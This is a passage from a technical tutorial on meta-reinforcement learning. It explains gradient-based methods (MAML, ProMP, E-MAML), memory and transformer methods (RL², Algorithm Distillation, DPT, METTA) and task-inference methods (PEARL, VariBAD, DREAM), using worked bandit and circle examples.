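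In supervised learning the examples for the inner step come from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the starting policy generates them, which creates two problems. First, the gradient is only an estimate. The standard policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, computes it from $N$ episodes as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} G(\tau_n)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_n),$$

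where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in episode $\tau$. This makes the actions in high-return episodes more probable. With a handful of episodes the estimate is noisy, and a step in a poor direction can make the policy worse.

The second problem is that the early episodes have to contain something to learn from. On the half circle, the policy doesn't change if every episode in a batch misses the goal, so a starting policy that spreads its episodes along the arc is more useful than one that always walks to the same point. The outer loop should therefore raise the probability of early episodes that lead to a good update.

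*ProMP* (Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that MAML's objective includes this credit but that the original code left it out. The code applied automatic differentiation to a formula whose first derivative is correct but whose second derivative treats the early episodes as a fixed dataset. Training therefore improved only how the agent used its data, not how it gathered them. First-order MAML has the same gap because it discards the entire factor containing this credit.

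Stadie and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a second term to the gradient. In their method, E-MAML, an early episode $\tau$ and a later episode $\tau'$ contribute

$$G(\tau')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\phi}(\tau') \;+\; G(\tau')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The first term is the original MAML update. The second makes early episodes more probable when the later return is high, regardless of their own return. This rewards the agent for risky or low-return exploration that improves its performance after adaptation.

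However, E-MAML gives every early episode in a batch the same credit. Suppose one of 20 episodes reaches the goal and the adapted policy then earns a return of 40. E-MAML credits all 20 with 40, including the 19 that contributed nothing to the update. The undeserved credit averages out over many batches, but it makes learning noisy.

The full gradient of MAML's objective weights each early episode differently, by

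$$\alpha\, \big(G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big)^{\!\top} \big(G(\tau')\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tau')\big).$$

This is the inner product of the gradient from the early episode and the gradient that would improve the adapted policy. It is large when the early episode moves the weights far in a direction that helps. The 19 episodes with zero return now get zero credit, and the one that reached the goal gets credit according to how much its update helped the adapted policy.

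### How ProMP makes this practical

Estimating that gradient exactly is difficult. An existing method called DiCE does so without bias, but it multiplies probabilities along the whole episode, which makes the estimate very noisy. Rothfuss and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Where the original code differentiates $\log \pi_\theta$ at each time step, theirs differentiates the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\theta_o}$, where $\pi_{\theta_o}$ is the policy that collected the data and stays constant. At $\theta = \theta_o$ both have the same first derivative, but their second derivatives differ:

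$$\nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta \qquad\text{against}\qquad \nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta + \nabla \log \pi_\theta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta^{\top}.$$

The extra product restores credit for individual actions, but the estimate still ignores how changing $\theta$ alters an action's value through the actions that follow it. Under certain conditions, this error vanishes as training approaches a local optimum. In three test environments, the DiCE gradient's standard deviation was on average 60% higher than this estimate's.

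ProMP (proximal meta-policy search) combines this estimate with limits on how far the policy may move in one round. It maximises

$$J^{\text{CLIP}}_i(\phi_i) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_o}, \pi_\theta), \qquad \phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{\text{LR}}_i(\theta).$$

$J^{\text{LR}}$ sums the probability ratios over an episode, each multiplied by how much better than expected the action turned out. $J^{\text{CLIP}}$ does the same for the adapted policy, but removes the incentive to move a ratio outside a narrow band around 1. The KL term penalises differences between the starting policy and the one that collected the data. These two limits let the algorithm safely take several outer steps on one batch of episodes. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, uses three passes over each batch.

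Rothfuss and colleagues tested the effect on exploration with a point agent whose goal is in one of four corners. The agent receives reward only when it comes close to the goal, and it was allowed three inner steps to adapt. The original MAML code learned no useful search and failed. E-MAML learned to wander along long, random paths, and its adapted policy slightly missed the goal. With the new estimate, the starting policy visited all four corners and the adapted policy reached the right one.

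ProMP also learned faster and reached higher final returns than MAML and E-MAML on six locomotion problems. Some of that advantage could have come from its limits on policy change, so the researchers also compared the gradient estimates alone, using the same plain outer update for each. ProMP's estimate again did best. Learning was slow with DiCE, the only unbiased estimate of the full gradient, and E-MAML did no better than the original MAML. The published curves average as few as three runs.

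Stadie and colleagues had found a benefit from E-MAML, probably because their tasks required more exploration. In their grid game, Krazy World, squares may give points, kill the agent or teleport it, and the colours and controls change from task to task. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and checked more types of square, although MAML eventually reached a similar score. In mazes, MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls, while E-MAML occasionally found the exit. Stadie and colleagues call it an open question whether the added term works by encouraging exploration.

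### What it costs, and when it is still worth it

On the cheetah, one adaptation step took 20 episodes, or 4,000 time steps, and three steps took 60 episodes, because each step needs fresh data from the current policy. Adapting a reward model to a person's comparisons reduces this data collection, since the inner step needs the person's answers rather than whole episodes.

Meta-training needs far more data than adaptation. Finn and colleagues used 40 locomotion tasks per round. If each task took 20 episodes before adaptation and 20 after, a round used 320,000 time steps, and 500 rounds used 160 million. The outer loop usually has to discard these episodes once the policy has changed. Beck and colleagues add that when tasks or inner-loop data are scarce, it may be better to skip the inner steps during meta-training and adapt only at meta-test time.

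The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that the inner loop is an ordinary learning algorithm. If the new task lies outside the training range, the agent can keep collecting episodes and taking gradient steps, and under the usual assumptions it will approach a policy that no small change can improve. Beck and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the robot chef. An agent adapting by gradient steps might touch a hot stove several times before it learned to stop, whereas an agent with a memory could learn from a single touch. But if no training kitchen had contained a stove, the agent with a memory would probably never learn to use one, while the gradient learner could with enough practice.

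This guarantee concerns the long run, and is weak even then. In the short run, a gradient step can make the agent perform worse, as Mehta and colleagues found with the humanoid. An agent that can practise many times in a simulator can recover from a bad first step, but one that has only a few attempts with a user may not be able to.

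## Adapting through memory

An agent with a memory can change its behaviour on a new task while its weights stay fixed. Its network computes each action from the current state and what it has stored, so a single reward can affect the next action, whereas MAML needs a batch of episodes to adapt.

Beck and colleagues explain why memory is enough for adaptation. All the tasks in a distribution can be treated as one problem in which the identity of the current task is hidden and stays the same from episode to episode. The agent's only evidence about the task is the states, actions and rewards so far. A policy that uses this whole history can therefore do as well as any agent that isn't told the task, if training finds the right policy.

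### A learning algorithm inside a recurrent network

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on series of episodes. The name refers to using one reinforcement learning algorithm (the outer loop) to produce another (the trained network).

At each step the network receives the current state $s_t$, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag $d$ that marks the end of an episode. It updates a memory vector $m_t$ and produces the probabilities of the next action:

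$$m_t = g_\theta(m_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t).$$

The agent keeps $m$ from one episode to the next and clears it only when the task changes. The outer loop maximises the reward over the whole series of $H$ episodes with $T$ steps each:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

This is the few-shot objective with $K = 0$. An action that earns no reward now can still raise the total if it gives the agent information it uses in a later episode.

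Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently developed the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance on every bandit problem they tried.

### Two arms and four pulls

A bandit problem shows what the memory has to hold. The agent repeatedly chooses between arms A and B, each of which pays 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose that each probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the best estimate of an arm's probability is $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. With four pulls, a series might go like this:

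| Pull | Arm | Reward | A: wins–losses | B: wins–losses | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1–0 | 0–0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1–1 | 0–0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1–1 | 1–0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1–1 | 2–0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Before pull 3, both arms have an estimate of 0.50, but B is the better choice. A win on B would raise its estimate to 0.67, while a win on A would raise A's only to 0.60. After a loss on either arm, the agent can switch to the other, whose estimate is still 0.50. The last two pulls yield 1.08 wins on average if the agent tries B and 1.05 if it stays with A. If only one pull were left, the arms would be equally good.

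The memory therefore has to hold the wins and losses for each arm, because the two averages alone wouldn't show how little the agent has learned about B. The agent also needs the number of pulls left, which Wang and colleagues supplied as an input.

What an agent needs to remember depends on the task distribution. In one version of Wang and colleagues' bandit task, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A win on arm A is then evidence against arm B, so the agent only needs to track one number, which is the count of wins on A and losses on B minus the count of losses on A and wins on B. When this number is +1, A is the better arm with probability 0.9. Training shapes the network's memory to keep whatever helps on the training tasks, so nobody has to program these counts in.

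### How good the learned strategies are

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an RL² network trained to its optimum behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, the best possible policy given the task distribution. In practice, it comes close on short problems. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights. On new bandits, it lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal or nearly so on such problems. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations.

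The learned strategy can also give up reward for information. In another test, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, while an eleventh gave at most 1 but revealed which of the ten was best. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total reward of 20.55. Trying the ten arms in turn would earn 11 on average. An agent makes a similar trade when it asks a user a question before acting.

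The network discounted old results more quickly when the payout probabilities changed faster during a series. It lost less reward than a learner with the best fixed rate, which is encouraging for agents whose users change their minds.

Wang and colleagues also recreated Harlow's experiment with pairs of photographs. From the second trial on, the trained agent always chose the rewarded photograph, as the monkeys had. However, only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the better of two networks and the best settings.

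Longer problems are harder to train on. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the RL² agent of Duan and colleagues earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index and 249.6 for random choice. On small random MDPs, it beat every hand-designed algorithm when it had 10 episodes, but fell behind several of them when it had 100. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy on the bandits, it matched that strategy's score, so the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning in the outer loop had not found it.

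### Imitating a learner

Transformer methods avoid this difficulty by replacing the outer loop's reinforcement learning with prediction. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary algorithm on each training task and saved its entire learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. A transformer then learned to predict each action from the steps before it, by minimising

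$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, s_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the histories and $h_{t-1}$ contains the preceding states, actions and rewards.

Behaviour improves over a history, so accurate prediction requires inferring how good the recent episodes were and what a slightly better policy would do next. On a new task, the transformer's context fills with its own attempts, and it follows each set of attempts with slightly better ones. A transformer trained only on expert episodes failed to explore or improve in most of the tests, because its data contained no examples of improvement.

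The context has to cover several episodes. In one grid world, the transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally, and it showed the first signs of learning at about one. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in a 3D maze, although it could not interact with the tasks during training. It also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it imitated. One way to do this is to keep only every tenth episode of a history, so that the transformer learns to improve more from one episode to the next.

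### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) does not need to see any improvement in its data. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a set $D$ of transitions from a task, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Even random actions can supply these transitions. The transformer also receives a separate state $s$ and learns to predict the best action $a^\star$ there:

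$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s, D_j\big)\right],$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ transitions, so the model practises with both little and much evidence.

DPT learns to explore even though this loss has no term for exploration. When there is little evidence, the best prediction spreads its probability over every action that might be best, and the agent samples from that prediction. After one win on arm A in the bandit above, A is the better arm with probability 2/3, so an ideal DPT chooses A two times out of three. This is posterior sampling, which has proven guarantees but is not quite optimal. After a win and a loss on A, DPT would choose each arm half the time, even though B is the better choice when two pulls remain. For tasks with several steps, the proof applies to a modified version that also takes its earlier actions in the episode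 as input.

The two transformers differ most when the data are poor. Lee and colleagues gave DPT random data with an average return of 1.1 on unseen goals in Dark Room, and it achieved a return of 61.5. DPT went straight to the goal if the data contained one visit to it. Algorithm Distillation did worse because it tries to improve on the policy in its context, and a small improvement on random behaviour is still poor. DPT also outperformed RL² when learning from its own attempts, but it had 40 episodes and RL² had only four.

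Algorithm Distillation needs a record of a learner gradually improving at every training task. DPT needs the right action for every training task, although Lee and colleagues found that actions from an ordinary agent, trained for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 tasks, worked about as well. If each task is a different user, simulated users can supply this data, but few real people would take part in 1,000 episodes. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replace the rewards in the context with preferences.

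### Larger models

After the Adaptive Agent, which used reinforcement learning throughout, researchers also scaled up the prediction methods. *Vintix* (2025) trained Algorithm Distillation on several domains at once. The resulting model could correct its own behaviour on training tasks, but showed only preliminary signs of adapting to variations of them. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) switched to DPT and trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in 10 domains, including robot hands, driving and heating control. Its output layer can represent several different good actions, whereas a simpler layer may average them and, for example, steer into an obstacle that can be passed on the left or the right.

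The model was tested on 46 held-out tasks, for which it received up to 2,500 transitions of expert demonstrations. The scores therefore measure how well it follows a good example. On a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the demonstrator's score, it reached 102% on driving, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two building-energy domains. On held-out Meta-World tasks, it improved on the first Vintix by 63%. Learning from its own attempts is harder. On the training tasks, where it started without examples, the model improved over successive episodes in most domains, and in four it was close to the demonstrator from the first episode.

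Language-model agents can train across episodes in a similar way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains them on games such as Minesweeper and tests them on games such as Mastermind.

### Long histories and METTA

Laskin and colleagues call long episodes the main limitation of their method. A transformer compares each new step with every stored step, so total computation grows with the square of the history's length. Polubarov and colleagues could fit no more than about 40 Meta-World episodes into their model's context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out, so the model would lose a preference that a user expressed once, long ago. A recurrent network does a fixed amount of computation per step but has to compress the whole history into one vector. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025)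 uses Mamba, a newer sequence model whose total computation grows only in proportion to the history's length.

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, divide the memory into two parts. Within an episode, the memory is a small network with weights $W$, which change at every step. Learned projections turn each new input into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The memory takes a gradient step towards producing the value when given the key, and the agent then reads it with the query:

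$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \big\|^2, \qquad y_t = f_{W_t}(q_t).$$

For example, let $f_W(k) = Wk$, with $W$ starting at 0, a step size of 0.5, and a key and value that are both 1. The first step moves $W$ to 0.5, and a second step on the same pair moves it to 0.75. The more often a pattern occurs, the more accurately the memory reproduces it. The rest of the network stays fixed at meta-test. Unlike MAML's inner step, the memory update needs no estimate of the return.

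At the end of each episode, METTA stores the memory's final output as a summary and resets $W$. In later episodes, an attention layer picks out the relevant summaries and combines them with the current output. The policy receives the result and the current state. After 25 episodes of 500 steps, the agent searches 25 summaries, whereas a full-history transformer searches 12,500 steps.

In ML10 and ML45, two Meta-World tests, METTA succeeded on more than 50% of attempts at kinds of manipulation it had not trained on. It beat the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. The agent could see the goal's position, so it mainly had to work out what kind of task it faced. All methods had the same limited amount of training, so the comparison partly reflects how quickly each one trains.

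The part of the memory that matters most depends on what is hidden from the agent. On ML10, turning off the updates to $W$ made little difference, but removing the summaries reduced success on new kinds of task to about 30%. The updates mattered much more in two tests with hidden goals. In a pushing task, they greatly raised success in the first episode, before any summaries existed. In a maze that gave no reward until the agent reached the goal, METTA visited 45% of the maze per episode, compared with 33% for TrMRL and 25% for ECET, two transformer methods. METTA's consecutive episodes still overlapped by 79%, but TrMRL's overlapped completely.

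METTA is faster only with long histories. The table shows the milliseconds needed to choose one action, with ECET attending to either 5 or 25 episodes.

| Context length in steps | METTA | TrMRL | ECET, 5 episodes | ECET, 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 21.7 | 105.4 |

Over a full series, METTA's computation grows as $H^2T$, TrMRL's as $H^2T^2$ and ECET's as $HT^3 + H^3T$. At 500 steps METTA uses 5 MiB of memory, about the same as TrMRL, while ECET with 25 episodes uses 101 MiB. On ML10, METTA trained in far fewer GPU hours than the transformers and about as many as the older, simpler methods.

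### After the trained number of episodes

An agent may stop improving once it has had as many episodes as it had in training. Duan and colleagues trained RL² to find a target in small mazes with two episodes per maze, then let it continue for five. They also tested it in larger mazes. These are the average numbers of steps it took when it reached the target:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
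| Small mazes | 52.4 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Large mazes | 180.1 | 151.8 | 169.3 | 162.3 | 169.3 |

The agent improved only in the second episode, then became slightly slower. It still had room to improve, because in some small mazes it lost track of the target and started searching again. It probably stopped improving because the training objective did not count rewards after the second episode, and because by the third episode its memory held a longer history than any it had processed before.

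The limit is not strict, since the Adaptive Agent kept improving for about twice the number of episodes it was trained on. Najar and colleagues trained METTA with five episodes per task, and its returns on a running-speed task stayed stable over 25 episodes, which does not show that it kept learning. Algorithm Distillation is less prone to the problem because its training windows come from every stage of a long learning history. Laskin and colleagues ran it for 1,000 episodes in the grid worlds. An agent that spends months with one user will need similar training windows, or training on much longer series of episodes.

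### Unfamiliar tasks

The assumptions that let an agent adapt quickly through memory can also hurt its performance when they don't hold. Wang and colleagues trained agents on bandits with linked arms, where a loss on one arm meant that the other was good. These agents did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms, because a loss on one arm no longer gave information about the other. In the maze experiment, the second episode was at least as short as the first in 92% of small mazes but in only 71% of the larger ones.

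An agent's training method affects how badly it fails when test tasks differ from training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on ten-armed bandits in which the good arms were nearly always odd-numbered, then tested them on bandits in which the good arms were mostly even-numbered. RL² could not learn the new bandits, whereas Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had been trained to imitate. UCB assumes nothing about which arms are good, and Algorithm Distillation's transformer had apparently copied enough of this method to learn the new bandits despite its skewed training data. RL² trains directly for reward, which encourages it to rely on the odd-numbered arms.

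Lee and colleagues' theory for DPT gives a rough measure of the risk. Their bound on the reward lost while learning is proportional to $\mathcal{C}$, the largest ratio between a task's probability at meta-test and its probability in training. If people with a certain preference make up 10% of users but only 1% of the training set, $\mathcal{C}$ is at least 10. If the training set contains no one with that preference, the bound gives no guarantee.

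## Adapting by working out which task it is

The memory-based agents of the last section had to learn from experience what to store. Task-inference methods fix this in advance. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, called its belief, and uses it to choose actions. On the half circle, the belief starts out spread evenly along the arc, and the agent rules out each stretch it crosses without reward. Once one goal remains, the agent is in the same position as a multi-task agent that receives the goal as an input. Beck and colleagues describe task inference as an attempt to turn meta-RL into this easier problem.

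### The Bayes-adaptive problem

Bayes' rule determines how a belief should change. The new probability of a task is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the latest observation if that task were the real one. Write $\tau_{:t}$ for everything the agent has observed on the task up to step $t$. Its belief over reward functions and dynamics is then

$$b_t(R, P) = p(R, P \mid \tau_{:t}).$$

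A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this belief part of the state. The agent is in a "hyper-state" $(s_t, b_t)$, and its rewards and transitions are averages over the tasks that are still possible:

$$R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b_t}\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P^+(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, b_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim b_t}\big[P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big].$$

After each step, Bayes' rule gives the next belief. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that maximises the expected total over all $H$ episodes of $T$ steps,

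$$\mathcal{J}^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT-1} \gamma^t R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t)\right].$$

This is the few-shot objective with $K = 0$. Setting the rewards of the first $K$ episodes to zero gives the version with free exploration.

Because the objective contains no bonus for curiosity, information is valuable only for the reward it makes possible later. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Bayes-optimal policy therefore explores only insofar as this raises the expected return in the time available. It cannot do better than a policy that knows the task from the start.

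Nobody can compute this policy except for very small problems. If the goal is at one of eight points and the agent rules them out one by one, there are 255 possible beliefs, one for each set of points that might remain. With 100 points, there are more than $10^{30}$. In most problems of interest, the designer also has no formula for the rewards and dynamics, and even one exact belief update may take too much computation.

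### Eight points on a circle

Posterior sampling is a common shortcut that avoids planning over beliefs, though it can waste a lot of time. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one task at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that task until the episode ends, and then updates the belief.

Suppose the goal is at one of eight evenly spaced points on a unit circle. The agent starts each episode at the centre and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. A posterior-sampling agent picks a point and walks straight to it. If it gets no reward, it still stays there until the episode ends, because the best policy for that goal would. After the first miss, that point's probability falls to zero and each of the others rises from 1/8 to 1/7. The agent never repeats a wrong guess, so it needs $(1 + 2 + \dots + 8)/8 = 4.5$ episodes on average to find the goal, compared with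 8 if it never updated the probabilities.

A better agent walks 1 unit to the first point and then follows the circle. Neighbouring points are $2\pi/8 \approx 0.785$ units apart along the circle, and the goal is on average 3.5 points beyond the first. The agent therefore travels $1 + 3.5 \times 0.785 \approx 3.75$ units on average and 6.5 at most, all within one episode. The Bayes-optimal agent does almost the same but walks in a straight line from each point to the next, which reduces the average to 3.68 units.

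The size of the advantage depends on how far the agent can walk in an episode:

| Travel possible per episode | Average episodes, guessing | Average episodes, following the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 units | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 units | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 6.5 units or more | 4.5 | 1 |

Both agents update their beliefs in the same way. The posterior sampling agent is slower because it can only use policies that are best for some known goal, and an agent that knew the goal would have no reason to search. With a user, posterior sampling would mean acting for a whole session as if a guess about that user were correct.

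### PEARL

Posterior sampling does make training simpler, because the policy only ever has to handle one hypothesis at a time. PEARL, short for "probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL", takes advantage of this. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* introduced the method, which represents each task by a task embedding $z$, a short vector. An encoder turns every transition $c_n = (s, a, r, s')$ into a Gaussian distribution over $z$ and multiplies the results:

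$$q_\phi(z \mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_\phi(c_n), \sigma^2_\phi(c_n)\big).$$

For example, suppose the embedding is a single number. If one transition gives a mean of 0 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.25, the product has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. The more certain transition gets more weight, and the combined belief is narrower than either. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result, which suits an MDP because the same transitions identify the task in any order.

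At the start of each episode the agent draws $z$ from this distribution, or from a standard normal distribution if it has no data yet, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ takes $z$ as an input. So does the critic $Q(s, a, z)$, a network that estimates the return to expect after an action. Meta-training minimises three losses, written here without discounting:

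$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a,z) - \big(r + \bar{V}(s', \bar{z})\big)\big]^2, \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(a \mid s, \bar{z})\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp Q(s,a,\bar{z})}{\mathcal{Z}(s)}\right)\right], \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} &= \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The critic loss compares the estimate with the reward plus $\bar V$, the value of the next state, which comes from a separate copy of the network. The actor loss makes actions with high estimates more probable, and $\mathcal{Z}$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A bar over $z$ means that the loss does not change the encoder through that term. The encoder learns from the critic loss and the KL loss, so $z$ comes to contain information that helps predict returns. The KL loss penalizes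 any other information in $z$, which reduces overfitting to the training tasks.

PEARL's main practical advantage is that it trains off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience collected by older versions of the policy. MAML and RL² mostly have to discard such experience. Reusing it is risky in meta-RL because at meta-test the encoder receives data from the current policy, which may differ from the stored experience. PEARL therefore trains the policy and critic on all stored experience but gives the encoder only recent transitions, which the agent collects afresh every 1,000 training steps. Performance fell significantly when the encoder was given old data as well.

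On six locomotion problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training samples than MAML, ProMP and RL², and on five of them its final performance was 50–100% higher. However, these scores exclude the agent's first two episodes on each task. The problems also required little searching, because the agent could work out things such as a target speed or direction from frequent rewards.

A harder test used sparse rewards on a half circle. With rewarded zones of radius 0.2 and 0.8, PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. Guessing would take about as many episodes for the smaller zone, since roughly eight such zones fit along the arc. A version with a single fixed estimate of $z$ instead of a distribution failed because it explored only through random variation in individual actions. Ren and colleagues keep PEARL's embedding but infer it from a person's comparisons, noting that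 inference networks of this kind depend heavily on dense rewards.

### VariBAD

PEARL's policy receives one sample of $z$, which does not show how uncertain the belief about the task is. VariBAD gives the policy the belief itself. A recurrent encoder updates a Gaussian belief $q_\phi(z \mid \tau_{:t})$ after every step, and the policy takes the belief's mean and standard deviation as inputs along with the state. The agent can therefore search while the belief is wide and head for the goal as soon as it narrows, within the same episode.

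The encoder learns by prediction. A second network, the decoder, receives a sample of $z$ and has to predict the states and rewards of the entire series of episodes, given the actions. At each step $t$ the two networks maximise

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:HT} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q_\phi(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

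ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound", because the quantity is never higher than the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts, and the second penalises changes to the belief that do not improve the predictions. The full objective adds the return $\mathcal{J}$ of the policy, whose weights are $\psi$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi, \theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathcal{J}(\psi, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{HT} \text{ELBO}_t(\phi, \theta)\right].$$

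The encoder receives only the steps up to $t$, but the decoder must also predict what comes later. This forces the belief to cover places that the agent has not visited. On the eight-point circle, after three empty points, a well-trained decoder should give each of the other five a reward probability of 1/5. The states and rewards are enough for training, so the designer doesn't have to describe the tasks. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately and do not let its loss change the encoder, which is faster and keeps the two losses from interfering. VariBAD does not use the decoder at meta-test, and all the weights stay fixed. Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD would reduce to RL².

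Zintgraf and colleagues tested the belief on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal and episodes of 15 steps. The decoder predicted no reward for cells the agent had visited, and the belief's variance dropped almost to zero once the agent found the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that already knew the goal by its second episode. VariBAD reached that level in its third episode, and posterior sampling did so only in its sixth.

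On four locomotion problems, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. RL² did worse than VariBAD on the cheetah that must run forwards or backwards, and it learned more slowly and less stably. VariBAD's faster adaptation than PEARL would matter most if a user had to wait through the first two episodes.

The belief does not help if the agent rarely finds a reward during meta-training. This is one reason VariBAD searched the sparse half circle poorly in the comparison with HyperX. According to Beck and colleagues, HyperX adds two temporary rewards to VariBAD's training, one for reaching new combinations of state and belief and one for reaching transitions that the decoder predicts badly. Both added rewards can shrink to zero during training, so the final policy maximises only the real reward.

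### Learning to explore separately

Suppose the eight-point task includes a sign that identifies the goal. The sign stands half a unit from the centre, in a direction between two of the points. An agent that read the sign first would travel only 1.56 units on average. An agent using posterior sampling would never read it, because the shortest path to any known goal does not pass the sign.

An agent such as RL² could in principle learn to read the sign, but training may discourage this. Early on, the agent doesn't know how to use the information on the sign, so reading it takes time and brings no extra reward. Training then makes reading less likely, which gives the agent even fewer chances to learn what the sign is for. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*.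 Their method, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, each with its own objective.

The exploitation policy learns first what to do when the task is known. Every training task has an identifier $\mu$, such as "task 7", which an encoder $F_\psi$ turns into an embedding $z$. The encoder and the exploitation policy maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\; z \sim F_\psi(z \mid \mu)}\big[V^{\pi}(z; \mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z; \mu),$$

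where $V^\pi$ is the expected return on task $\mu$. The mutual information $I(z;\mu)$ makes it costly to store anything about the task in $z$, so the embedding should keep the position of the goal and drop, say, the colour of the walls.

The exploration policy then learns to collect the information in $z$. A decoder $q_\omega$ estimates $z$ from what the agent has observed so far, and each step earns the amount by which it improves the estimate, minus a small cost $c$ for taking time:

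$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F_\psi(z \mid \mu)}\left[\log \frac{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] - c.$$

If $z$ identified only the goal, reading the sign would raise the probability of the right point from 1/8 to 1, for a reward of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ before subtracting the penalty. Visiting a point and finding it empty would give a reward of only $\log(8/7) \approx 0.13$, and visiting a random point would give 0.38 on average. The exploration policy can therefore learn to read the sign before the exploitation policy can reach any goal. At meta-test the agent explores for an episode, the decoder estimates $z$, and the exploitation policy uses the estimate in later episodes.

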